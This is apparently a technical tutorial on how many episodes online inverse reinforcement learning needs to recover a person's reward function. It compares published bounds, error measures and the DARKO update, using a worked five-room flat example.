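# How many episodes online inverse reinforcement learning needs to recover a human's reward

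## What online inverse reinforcement learning is and what counts as a sample

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Its output is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers where the person wants the result more. The person whose behaviour is observed is called the demonstrator (many papers write "expert"). In online IRL, the evidence arrives in episodes, which are single runs of behaviour such as a walk from the bedroom to the kitchen, and a learning program (the learner) revises its estimate of the reward function as they arrive. The number of episodes the learner needs is the method's sample complexity. Researchers report it in several units and under different assumptions about what the learner already has, so a published number is hard to interpret without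 knowing its unit and assumptions.

### States, actions and value

That model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the person got there.

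All calculations from here on use the example of a person in a small flat. The flat has five rooms in a ring, the person either carries a cup or does not, and a lamp is either on or off, so there are S = 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states. The person has A = 4 actions: walk one room clockwise, walk one room counterclockwise, pick up or put down the cup, and flip the lamp switch. An episode lasts H = 10 steps.

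A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a policy is the total reward the person can expect from following it. The value of an action, usually written Q, is the expected total reward if the person takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state.

Some papers add up reward over H steps. Others sum over infinitely many steps and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In the flat, γ = 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of an immediate one. The weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the same as H, so people convert between the two conventions by interchanging H and 1/(1 − γ). *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) does this when comparing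 its bound with an older one. This conversion is rough, since the weights add up to only 6.5 if the discounted sum also stops after ten steps.

The flat has 20 × 4 = 80 state-action pairs, and a reward that may also change from step to step has 800 separate entries. Most practical methods assume something much smaller, a linear reward:

r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

The φ's are features, which the learner can observe directly, and the θ's are weights, which it has to infer. The flat has d = 6 features: being in the kitchen, being in the living room, being in the study, carrying the cup, having the lamp on, and walking. If the person's weights are 0.5 for the kitchen, 0.3 for the cup and −0.1 for walking, then standing in the kitchen with the cup earns 0.8 per step. The learner now has to find six numbers instead of 80 or 800. A bound for linear rewards and a bound for unrestricted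 ones therefore apply to different problems, even when both use the same flat.

### The inverse problem and the imperfect demonstrator

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They gave algorithms for a learner that knows the whole policy and for one that has only a finite set of trajectories, and in each case found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

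Their demonstrator never errs. To allow for errors, much of the later work uses the Boltzmann-rational rule, under which the person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). Suppose the person can either go to the kitchen, which has value 1.0, or go to the living room, which has value 0.5. The chance of choosing the kitchen depends only on the difference between the two values and equals 1/(1 + exp(−0.5β)). This is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 2 and 99.3% at β = 10.

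The same arithmetic shows how much evidence one observation provides. If the learner is comparing the true reward with one rival that swaps the two values, a single walk to the kitchen favours the true reward by 2.7 to 1 when β = 2 and by 148 to 1 when β = 10. The learner therefore needs more episodes when the person is less reliable.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) derives this rule as the best policy for someone who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The paper's β multiplies the bonus, so it is the inverse of the β used here, and a higher value means a noisier demonstrator. Behaviour depends only on the product of β and the weights. Doubling every weight and halving β changes none of the probabilities, so a learner needs another source for β to recover the size of the weights. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse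 Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its main results that the learner knows β.

### Three settings that share the word "online"

In the streaming setting, the learner only watches. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this setting as a series of sessions, each of which uses the behaviour seen since the last session to revise the previous reward estimate. The learner knows the states, actions and transition probabilities from the start, and lacks only the reward. A session can be as short as one state-action pair, while Rhinehart and Kitani (2016), in *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, end an episode whenever the person wearing the camera stops. Anyone who puts a sensor in the flat and waits is in this setting, and can use the calculation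 under "Calculate how many watched episodes are needed".

In the interactive setting, the learner chooses its own actions. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024), the learner can take any action in its current state, and the demonstrator gives feedback at every step. The feedback is either the action the demonstrator would have taken or a yes or no on whether the demonstrator might take the learner's action.

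Lindner and colleagues give an example of why the learner has to explore as well as ask. Four paths lead to different objects, and the demonstrator recommends the path to a carrot. The demonstrator may like carrots best, or may prefer the treasure on another path but know that path is nearly impassable. The learner can tell which explanation is right only by finding out what the paths are like. The matching calculation is under "Calculate the number when the learner can explore and ask".

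Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a third arrangement, in which the same person faces a sequence of different tasks. The person's reward in each task is the sum of a known part specific to that task and an unknown part that stays the same across tasks, such as care for health or for other people. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the person's own best policy by more than a set tolerance, it counts as a mistake, and the person gives a demonstration. Amin, Jiang and Singh count the total number of mistakes, so tasks without a mistake don't add to the total ("Count mistakes when each episode is a new task").

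Amin and colleagues also study a learner that picks the tasks itself. Villin and colleagues study a similar setting, in which the reward stays fixed and the learner chooses the environment for the person's next demonstration. Numbers from these settings belong under "Choose the demonstrations that teach most" and do not carry over to a learner that must take episodes as they come.

### Error, confidence and bounds

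Most guarantees in this literature are PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, which means that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) gives such a guarantee for the feasible reward set, which is the set of all reward functions under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. There, ε limits the distance between the estimated set and the true one. For the flat, δ = 0.05 and, unless stated otherwise, ε = 0.1, so the method must come within 0.1 with probability at least 0.95. The quantity that ε limits varies from paper to paper.

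An upper bound is a number of samples that is enough for a particular method to succeed on every problem in some class. A lower bound is a number below which no method can succeed on all of them. Both bounds concern the hardest problems in the class, so they don't predict how many samples a particular flat needs. An easy flat may need far fewer than the upper bound, and possibly fewer than the lower bound.

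Authors usually state bounds in order-of-magnitude notation. O(S²) means that the number grows no faster than the square of S, up to a constant factor. Ω does the same job for lower bounds, and a tilde over the letter means that logarithms have gone too. The notation is good for seeing what happens when the flat doubles in size. It is bad for planning, as a case with an explicit formula makes plain. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an upper bound of order S² log(SA), which for the flat comes to about 1,750. Their full formula is

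m ≥ (64 / (α b²)) × [((S − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²]² × ln(4SA/δ)

Here b is the margin by which the demonstrator's action beats every alternative, and α is the smallest probability of moving from the starting state to any given state in one step. Setting both to 1 for simplicity gives about 1.8 billion samples, a million times the order-of-magnitude figure, and smaller values of either raise it further. Much of the total comes from the discount factor, because 1/(1 − γ) is raised to the fourth power, which alone contributes a factor of 10,000.

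*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a companion lower bound of order S log S, or about 60 for the flat. (Its abstract writes this bound with an O, where Ω is usual.) The figures 60, 1,750 and 1.8 billion all come from closely related versions of one problem. Metelli and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, but the constants in front, 8 and 1/1024, differ by a factor of 8,192.

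The formula for the number of episodes also depends on whether the error is squared. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. The error itself therefore falls as 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. The number of episodes needed is proportional to 1/ε if ε is the squared error, and to 1/ε² if ε is the error itself.

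### What one sample contains

Two sample complexities may be in different units even when ε, δ and the error measure are the same. The table lists the main units as they apply to the flat.

| Unit | What one unit asks of the person | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Watched episode | Ten steps of ordinary behaviour | Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour |
| Round | A batch of m episodes in an environment the learner chose | Villin and colleagues |
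| Interactive episode | Ten answers, one at each state the learner reaches | Zhao and colleagues |
| Simulator query | One answer about a state the learner names, or none if the policy is known | Metelli and colleagues |
| Transition sample | Nothing, since the policy is given | Komanduru and Honorio |
| Mistake | A judgement that the proposal was poor, then a demonstration of the whole policy | Amin and colleagues |

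Some of these convert easily. A hundred watched episodes contain 1,000 state-action pairs, although neighbouring steps of one walk reveal some of the same information. Villin and colleagues' transfer error falls as 1/n in the number of rounds n, and with m = 20 the person makes twenty walks per round. A demonstration in Amin and colleagues' sense can't be converted into a number of episodes when chance plays a part in the flat. It reveals either the full policy or how often the policy visits each state on average, and no finite number of watched episodes gives either exactly.

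Simulator queries need the most care. A generative model is a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action the learner chooses, and in this literature it often returns the demonstrator's action too. The uniform strategy that Metelli and colleagues analyse queries every combination of state, action and step, 800 in the flat, and repeats the sweep until its error estimate drops below ε. No one watching a person at home can do this, because the person decides where to go and may never enter the study with the cup in hand and the lamp off.

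A large share of these samples also has nothing to do with the person. Lindner and colleagues split the error in the recovered reward into two parts:

reward error ≤ (cost of a wrong action) × (error in the demonstrator's action probabilities) + (value of the next states) × (error in the transition probabilities)

Only observations of the demonstrator reduce the first part. Walking around the flat, or querying a simulator of it, reduces the second. Komanduru and Honorio, like Metelli and colleagues in their main theorems, assume that the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy. This sets the first part to zero, so their sample complexities count only the samples needed to learn how the environment works. The streaming learner of Arora and colleagues already knows the environment, so the second part is zero and it needs samples only of human behaviour.

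Theorists have a reason to treat the human's policy as the part that takes few samples to learn. An optimal demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation reveals that choice the first time it is observed. In the flat, one action for each state and step, 20 × 10 = 200 in all, determines the whole policy, whereas transition probabilities must be estimated from repeated samples. A Boltzmann-rational person has some chance of taking any action, so their policy must also be estimated from repeated observations. If the flat's dynamics are known and its occupant is fallible, a bound on transition samples is therefore almost no help in deciding how long to watch.

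## Decide what must be recovered and how error is measured

A person who never errs starts in the bedroom, between the kitchen and the study, and always walks to the kitchen. One episode is enough if the target is the preferred room, but no number of episodes can recover the size of the preference, because someone who values the kitchen 0.01 more than the study takes exactly the same walks as someone who values it 0.9 more.

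Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a way to tell such cases apart before counting samples. They start with the set of all rewards that fit the feedback and a loss that measures how bad a wrong answer is for the intended use. The learner chooses the answer whose worst loss over the set is smallest, and Lazzati and Metelli call this loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback. Suppose each room's reward lies between 0 and 1. The kitchen's reward can then exceed the study's by anything from 0 to 1, so the safest guess is 0.5, which may be off by 0.5. An accuracy of ε = 0.1 is therefore impossible from these walks, however many there are. If the aim is only to copy the walk, the uninformativeness is zero. Before judging a claimed number of episodes, a reader can assume that the learner already knows the person's policy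 exactly and work out what would still be uncertain.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, it makes every action optimal. If the person never errs, their choices also don't determine the reward's scale, since doubling every reward changes no choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) removes both problems by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. The size of ε means little unless the normalisation is also given. Under this one, the average reward over the flat's 80 pairs is 0.0125, so an error of 0.1 in one entry is eight times the average. If rewards instead lie between −1 and 1, the same error is a twentieth of the range.

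A less obvious freedom is potential shaping. Pick any function ψ of the state and the step, called a potential, and add to the reward

u_h(s, a) = ψ_h(s) − (expected ψ_{h+1} at the next state), with ψ_{H+1} = 0

Let ψ be 0.2 whenever the person holds the cup and 0 otherwise. Picking up the cup lowers the reward by 0.2, and putting it down raises it by 0.2. A person who still has the cup when the last step begins gets the 0.2 back on that step, and picking it up on the last step doesn't change the reward. For someone who starts without the cup, these changes add up to zero over the episode whatever they do, so the best behaviour stays the same.

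Errors do not remove this freedom. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, who credit potential shaping to Ng and colleagues (1999), prove that only two kinds of change leave the behaviour of their noisy demonstrator as it was: potential shaping, and changes to the reward of state-action pairs that the person never visits. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives every reward that fits such a person in one line, here with β = 1:

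r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ × (expected ν_{t+1} at the next state)

Here π_t(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a, and ν is any function of state and step that is zero after the last step. Because ν can take any value at each state and step of the flat, 200 of the reward's 800 dimensions remain undetermined even when the action probabilities are known exactly.

Restricting the form of the reward can close them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers rewards that depend only on the state. Behaviour identifies such a reward up to an added constant if and only if constant potentials are the only ones whose shaping terms depend on the state alone. Suppose every action in the flat works as intended. For a shaping term to depend on the state alone, its potential must be equal in all the states that the person can reach in one step from the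 same state. Every action changes the room, the cup or the lamp, and the ring has an odd number of rooms, so these equalities link all 20 states and the potential must be constant. In a flat with six rooms, the states would fall into two groups, and the person would switch groups at every step whatever they did. An extra reward for being in one group would never affect a choice, so no amount of data could reveal it.

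A learner that knows β can also work out all six weights of the linear reward (d = 6) from exact action probabilities, because no nonzero shaping term can be written with its six features. If the features covered all five rooms, the learner could determine the room weights only up to a shared constant, because raising all five by the same amount adds a constant to the reward at every step.

The other remedy is to normalise the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this by selecting one reward from each family of equivalent rewards. This makes the answer unique by convention, but the person's own reward may not be the one selected. A claim that a method "recovers the reward" to within ε may then apply only to the selected reward.

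### The feasible reward set, term by term

For a demonstrator who never errs, theorists usually make the ambiguity itself the target and ask for the whole feasible reward set. Metelli and colleagues write its members explicitly. A reward is feasible exactly when some non-negative numbers A and some numbers V, with V_{H+1} = 0, satisfy

r_h(s, a) = −A_h(s, a) × 1{the demonstrator never takes a in s at step h} + V_h(s) − Σ p_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′)

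The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over possible next states s′. Read from left to right:

- **The advantage term** is a penalty on actions that the demonstrator never takes. It can be any size, including zero.
- **V_h(s)** is the total reward that the demonstrator can still expect from this state onwards.
- **The expected next V** is what remains to be earned after this step. Subtracting it from V_h(s) leaves what the step itself must pay.

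The two V terms together form a potential-shaping term, which is the freedom described above. The formula also allows an arbitrary penalty for each untaken action.

Suppose the person in the bedroom has one walk left before the last step, and the true weights are 0.5 for the kitchen, −0.1 for walking and zero for everything else. At the last step, the kitchen is worth 0.5 and the study 0. The bedroom is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and walking to the study is 0.5 worse than walking to the kitchen. The formula gives 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for the walk to the kitchen and −0.5 + 0.4 − 0 = −0.1 for the walk to the study, which both match the true weight for walking. If the penalty were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the formula would give +0.3 for the walk to the study, but the person would still go to the kitchen, so the data are consistent with either penalty.

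The sign before the next V should be a minus, as Metelli and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both write it. Lindner and colleagues print a plus, which in this example would make the walk to the kitchen worth 0.9.

The formula depends on whether the person ever takes an action, not how often. A Boltzmann-rational person eventually takes every action in every state they keep visiting, so the penalty drops out and the formula allows only rewards under which all actions are equally good. With more and more data, a learner that applies the formula to such a person will conclude that the person has no preferences. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines a separate feasible set for imperfect demonstrators, which contains the rewards under which the person falls short of the optimum by an amount in a known range that someone has to supply.

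Definitions also differ in where the behaviour must be optimal. Metelli and colleagues require optimal behaviour in every state at every step, including states the person never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the person collects the highest possible total reward from the starting state, which is closer to what we can learn from watching episodes.

### Targets from weak to strong

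To predict the person's next goal, the learner needs the probability that they head for each room, and an error is a wrong or badly calibrated prediction. The ambiguity in the reward does not affect these predictions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that a potential shifts the scores of all actions in a state by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. A learner could even skip the reward and count the person's choices in each state, but it would then have no prediction for states it has not seen.

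**Matching the demonstrator's performance.** A robot that acts in a person's place should earn about as much of the person's own reward as the person does. Lazzati and Metelli measure the error as the difference between the robot's total reward and the person's. If the robot works in the same flat where the person demonstrated the task, copying the person's policy makes this difference zero, whatever the reward is.

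Lazzati and colleagues use a related measure of a candidate reward's error, which is the highest total that any policy could earn under the candidate minus the total that the demonstrator's policy earns. In their example, someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate gives the muffin 0.99 and another gives it 0, while both give the cake 1 and the soup 0. The feasible set excludes both candidates because they rank the cake first. The measure gives them errors of 0.01 and 1, which fits the intuition that 0.99 is nearly right. But it also gives an error of 0 to a reward that is zero everywhere, and dividing any candidate by 100 divides its error by 100. The measure is therefore good for rejecting candidates on a fixed scale, but a low error alone is weak evidence that a candidate is the person's goal.

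Recovering **the whole feasible set** keeps every explanation of the behaviour and leaves the choice among them for later, but it needs much more data. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in the worst case a learner must see the demonstrator's action in every state, even when the reward is linear and the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. Their proof uses S states, each a separate one-step choice between two actions, and a single feature that marks one of the actions. If the person takes the marked action in every state, the feature's weight can be anything from 0 to 1, but if they take the other action in even one state, the weight must be 0. A learner that has skipped one state cannot tell these cases apart. Observing every state is manageable with the flat's 20 states but hopeless if the state is a camera image.

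The target can be **the weights, up to the part that behaviour cannot identify**. Only this target includes how much the person values the kitchen compared with the cup. A person who always chooses perfectly never reveals this, but the learner can recover it if the person errs more often between options of similar value ("Allow for a human who errs, varies or is still learning").

Weights matter most when the surroundings change. Potential shaping is harmless only under the transition probabilities used to compute it. If the cup in the earlier example is on a high shelf in a new flat, and half of all attempts to pick it up fail, each attempt still subtracts the extra 0.2 from the reward. The person gets the 0.2 back only half the time, so the shaping lowers the reward by 0.1 per attempt on average. The shaped reward therefore discourages picking up the cup, even though it was as good as the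 true reward in the old flat.

### Measuring the error in a set of rewards

Metelli and colleagues compare the estimated set with the true one by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any of the flat's 800 entries. This standard is demanding because one badly estimated entry counts in full, even if it describes a corner that nobody visits. But it also limits the loss from planning with the estimated reward. An error of ε in the reward becomes an error of order Hε in the value of the resulting policy, so ε = 0.1 can mean a loss on the order of 1 over the flat's ten steps.

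For some restricted rewards, the standard also allows a small error in the transition probabilities to cause a large error in the recovered set. Metelli and colleagues show that this does not happen for unrestricted rewards, but they give a counterexample with rewards that depend only on the state. The demonstrator picks an action that leads to one of two states, and the chance of the better state is slightly above one half. If the learner's estimate is slightly below one half, it infers that the person prefers the worse state. The true and recovered sets are then at least 1 apart, however small the error in the probability. Rewards that stay the same from step to step have a similar problem. A bound for unrestricted rewards therefore does not necessarily hold for a simpler class.

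Lindner and colleagues measure error by its effect on behaviour, comparing the values achieved in the real environment by a policy planned with the estimated reward and estimated environment against those of an optimal policy under the true reward. Their criterion requires every reward in the true candidate set to have a good match in the estimated set ("recall"), and every reward in the estimated set to have a good match in the true set ("precision"). The conference version takes the worst case over all states, actions and steps, while the revised version considers only the first step from the starting state, so papers that cite the criterion may mean different requirements.

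Zhao and colleagues object that this measure can miss large errors in the reward. They treat the explicit formula as a reward mapping, a function that turns each choice of V and A into a reward, and compare the true and estimated rewards that come from the same V and A. The distance between two rewards is the average difference between the values they give a policy, taken at the step where that average is largest. Their strongest measure is the largest such distance over all policies and all choices of V and A.

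They construct two problems whose distance is 0 by the measure of Lindner and colleagues and at least 1 by their own. In a version set in the flat, episodes last two steps and every action leads to the kitchen, but the learner believes that every action leads to the study. The person starts in the kitchen and always takes the same action, and the learner knows which one. V is 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and A is 0. The true reward in the kitchen is then 1 − 1 = 0 at the first step and 1 at the second, for a total of 1. The estimated reward is 1 − 0 = 1 at the first step and 1 at the second, for a total of 2 in the real flat.

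Someone who plans with that reward in the imagined flat still gets the right policies, because the errors in the reward and the environment cancel. Zhao and colleagues prove that this always happens when the learner has the demonstrator's policy right, however wrong it is about the environment. The measure of Lindner and colleagues is adequate if the robot will only imitate, but not if someone will use the reward outside the learner's model. The example cannot arise for a streaming learner that knows the transition probabilities, and the choice between the two measures then matters much less.

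### When a close estimate is safe to plan with

A reward estimate can be close to the true reward under one policy and still lead a planner to choose a worse one. Suppose the true reward is 0.5 per step in the kitchen and 0 in the study, and the learner estimates the kitchen correctly but gives the study 0.9. The true and estimated rewards agree perfectly under the policy of going to the kitchen and staying there. But a planner that uses the estimate will choose the study and lose 0.5 on every step it spends there. If the learner had given the study −0.9 instead, the error would have been just as large, but the planner would have chosen the kitchen.

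Zhao and colleagues turn this into a guarantee that holds under two conditions. The estimate must be within ε of the true reward under some policy that is itself within ε̄ of optimal, and it must not exceed the true reward for any action in any state at any step. A policy that is within ε′ of optimal for the estimate is then within ε + ε′ + 2ε̄ of optimal for the true reward. With ε = 0.1, ε′ = 0.05 and ε̄ = 0, the policy's expected total reward over an episode is at most 0.15 below optimal.

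Their algorithms meet the second condition by subtracting a margin from each estimated reward, with a larger margin where the learner has fewer observations. This is sensible for planning but makes the estimates a poor guide to the human's preferences, because a room can get a low estimate just for being rarely visited.

The ban on overestimates is necessary because the first condition covers only one good policy. If the estimate is within ε under every policy, the values of the optimal and chosen policies are each off by at most ε, so the loss is at most 2ε + ε′ even without the ban. Watched episodes are rarely enough to establish that accuracy for every policy, since they mostly cover what the person already does.

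Even with both conditions met, the guarantee compares an estimated reward with the true reward that has the same V and A. It does not determine which V and A belong to the person, so someone still has to choose a member of the set.

### Picking one reward from the set

Many methods return whichever feasible reward their optimiser finds. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call this the best-case approach, because the chosen reward works in other settings only by luck. The worst-case approach minimises the largest loss over the feasible set. They think this can be too cautious, and it is generally hard to compute. They instead propose an average, the centroid of a bounded part of the feasible set.

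The hard part is choosing what to average over. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 looks neutral, but they prove that it can make some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. They bound the value and advantage functions instead of the reward, which gives every deterministic policy equal weight, and likewise every stochastic policy whose action probabilities stay above a set minimum. The centroids then have simple forms, up to rescaling:

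- If the person never errs, the reward is 1 for the action they take in each state they visit, and 0 for the other actions there.
- If the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, the reward is the logarithm of the action's probability.
- If the person is Boltzmann-rational over the optimal action values, the reward is the logarithm of the action's probability divided by that of the most likely action.

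If a person with β = 2 goes to the kitchen 73% of the time and to the living room 27%, the last form gives the kitchen 0 and the living room log(0.27/0.73), or about −1. Dividing by β gives −0.5, the actual difference in value. For the person who never errs, the action taken gets 1 and the rest get 0, whether the preference was slight or strong.

In the original environment, an optimal policy for the centroid is also optimal for the person's true reward, provided the assumption about how the person errs is right. This is less certain in other environments. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, the resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrated actions when the new environment reversed the directions of movement. In the flat, if the person is assumed to choose perfectly, the centroid rewards "walk clockwise from the bedroom" and contains no term for the kitchen. If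 a renovation swapped the kitchen and the study, the centroid would still favour the clockwise walk, which now ends in the study. The centroid is a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but a learner that has recovered it has not necessarily found the person's goal.

The table lists the targets with the measures that suit them.

| Target | Error measure | What a small error permits |
|---|---|---|
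| Next goal | Wrong or badly calibrated predictions | Anticipating the person in the same flat |
| Demonstrator's performance | Difference in total reward | Acting in the person's place in the same flat |
| A given candidate reward | Shortfall of the person's policy under it (Lazzati and colleagues) | Rejecting bad candidates on a fixed scale |
| Feasible set, entry by entry | Hausdorff distance (Metelli and colleagues) | Keeping every explanation, and planning with a loss of order Hε |
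| Feasible set, by its effect on behaviour | Value lost by planning with the estimate (Lindner and colleagues) | Imitating, but not moving the reward to another model |
| Reward mapping | Worst value difference for the same V and A (Zhao and colleagues) | Planning with any chosen member of the set |
| Centroid of the feasible set | Largest error in any entry (Lazzati and Metelli) | A single default reward that favours the demonstrated actions |
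| Identifiable part of the weights | Error in the weights (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | Comparing strengths of preference, and planning in a changed flat if no ambiguity remains |

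## Update the reward estimate after each episode

A learner watching the flat can revise its six weights after each walk by comparing what the person did with what it expected under its current weights. Rhinehart and Kitani's method, DARKO ("Discovering Agent Rewards for K-futures Online"), uses this comparison. Its guarantee has explicit constants, so we can use it to calculate a number of episodes.

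### How DARKO turns one walk into one update

The input is video from a camera on the person's head. DARKO starts without a map, a list of states or a list of goals, and repeats five steps:

1. It tracks the camera's position and detects when the person picks up or puts down an object. New combinations of position, held objects and last stopping place become new states, and the observed moves fill in a table of transitions.
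2. When the camera stops moving, it records the place as a goal and ends the episode.
3. It computes the policy of someone who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness under the current weights. From that policy it works out the average value of each feature to expect during the episode.
4. It adds λ × (observed average − expected average) to the weights, where λ is a small step size.
5. If the length of the weight vector, √(θ₁² + … + θ_d²), now exceeds a limit B, it shrinks the vector to length B.

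Suppose the person spends seven of ten steps in the kitchen, but the current weights predict two. The kitchen's weight then rises by 0.5λ. A feature that occurs as often as predicted keeps its weight.

Rhinehart and Kitani's printed listing has the opposite sign in step 4, which would lower the kitchen's weight after every long visit there. The listing swaps the text's names for the observed and expected counts. The update here raises the likelihood of the person's actions. The listing also sums features over the whole episode, but the update here uses averages because the proof of the guarantee requires values between 0 and 1.

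DARKO uses the weights to forecast where a walk will end:

P(goal | walk so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(value of the goal from here − its value from the start)

If the first few steps raise the kitchen's value by 1 and leave the living room's unchanged, the kitchen's probability rises from 50% to 73%.

### From a regret bound to a number of episodes

DARKO's loss for one episode is the average over its steps of −log(probability given to the person's action). Its regret after t episodes is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights of length at most B, chosen in hindsight. Rhinehart and Kitani prove that

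regret ≤ 2B√(2td)

Dividing by t gives the average regret per episode. To bring that below a target η, the learner needs

t ≥ 8B²d/η²

DARKO's test environments have between 24 and 44 features. With d = 40, B = 1 and η = 0.5, the formula gives 8 × 40/0.25 = 1,280 episodes. Rhinehart and Kitani recorded about 200 episodes across five environments, and DARKO learned each environment separately, from about 40 episodes. For the flat, with d = 6, the formula gives 192 episodes for η = 0.5 and 4,800 for η = 0.1. An average regret of 0.5 means that the learner gives the person's actions, in geometric average, 61% of the probability that the best fixed weights would give them.

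The constant is four times larger than it has to be. The proof starts from a standard result for online gradient descent:

regret ≤ B²/(2λ) + λ × (sum of squared gradient lengths)

Each gradient is the difference between two vectors whose d entries lie between 0 and 1, so its entries lie between −1 and 1 and its squared length is at most d. The proof uses a looser bound of 4d. With d instead and the best step size, λ = B/√(2td), the regret is at most B√(2td) and the number of episodes required falls to 2B²d/η². This reduces the requirement from 1,280 episodes to 320, and from 192 to 48 in the flat.

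The limit B has to be chosen as carefully as d. DARKO has no separate β, so a more reliable person has larger weights. The flat's true weights have length 0.59 when β = 1, which fits under B = 1. At β = 10 the length is 5.9, and the published formula gives 6,720 episodes for η = 0.5. The formula therefore requires more episodes for a person who errs less, even though each of their choices provides more evidence. This is because the bound holds for every possible sequence of episodes, including ones that no sensible person would produce, and a learner with large weights can make confident but wrong predictions about those.

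The bound holds without any assumptions about the person, so it can't guarantee anything about the person's reward. Low regret means that the learner predicts almost as well as the best fixed weights, which may themselves predict badly. Regret can also stay low when the learner is very wrong about something rare. If the person enters the study in one episode out of 50, and a wrong weight adds 2 per step to the learner's regret in that episode, the average regret rises by only 0.04. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025), which covers a person whose goals change over time, bounds the cumulative loss of its streaming update in two theorems and uses a separate theorem to relate a small fitting error to accurate parameters. The section "Calculate how many watched episodes are needed" covers guarantees on the weights themselves.

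### Faster regret bounds from 2025 and 2026

DARKO's total regret may grow with √t. Recent work on inverse optimisation, which infers an objective from someone's choices among options, achieves much slower growth when the person always picks the best option. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026), the learner recomputes its estimate after every demonstration, and its regret grows as d log T over T rounds if the situations arrive at random. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026) keeps total regret below 13√d for any number of rounds and any sets of options.

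The second result requires t ≥ 13√d/η, which is 64 rounds for d = 6 and 165 for d = 40, both at η = 0.5. Reducing η to 0.1 multiplies these numbers by 5, compared with 25 under DARKO's formula. The numbers are not directly comparable with DARKO's, because regret in inverse optimisation is the reward lost by acting on the estimate, while DARKO's regret is a loss in log-probability. A round is also a single choice, so using this result in the flat means treating a whole walk as one choice and rescaling its features to fit the theorem.

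The same paper contains an example of low regret without recovery. Its main theorem also limits the distance between the learner's current weights and the true ones to 1.46 times the greatest length the true weights could have, and this limit does not shrink with more rounds. A learner that always answered "all weights are zero" would have a better guarantee, since its distance from the true weights could never exceed that length.

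*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) allows for human error by working with a finite list of candidate rewards. After each demonstration, the learner lowers the weight of candidates under which the person chose badly and raises the weight of candidates under which its own prediction was bad. For arbitrary demonstrations, the worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(T log N) + log N, where N is the number of candidates. If each of the flat's six weights can be −0.5, 0 or 0.5, then N = 3⁶ = 729 and log N is 6.6. Ignoring constants and the smaller term, reducing the average regret to 0.5 takes about 26 rounds, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 660.

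*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) finds that the growth with T disappears, except for a rounding term that the user controls, if the learner may give two or more answers per round and only the best one counts. This would apply to a robot that can prepare for two destinations at once, but not to one that must commit to a single room.

### What DARKO achieved on real video

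Rhinehart and Kitani collected video in two homes, two offices and a laboratory. In each place, users recorded three or four long sequences, each representing a day of behaviour. The average walk took 21 seconds. The users followed scripts they had helped to write, such as getting a snack and a plate in the kitchen and eating at the dining table, so their behaviour was probably more regular than in ordinary life.

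The score is the average probability that a method gave to the true goal. All methods updated after every episode. The baselines were a max-margin event detector, logistic regression, a recurrent neural network and a uniform guess over the goals found so far.

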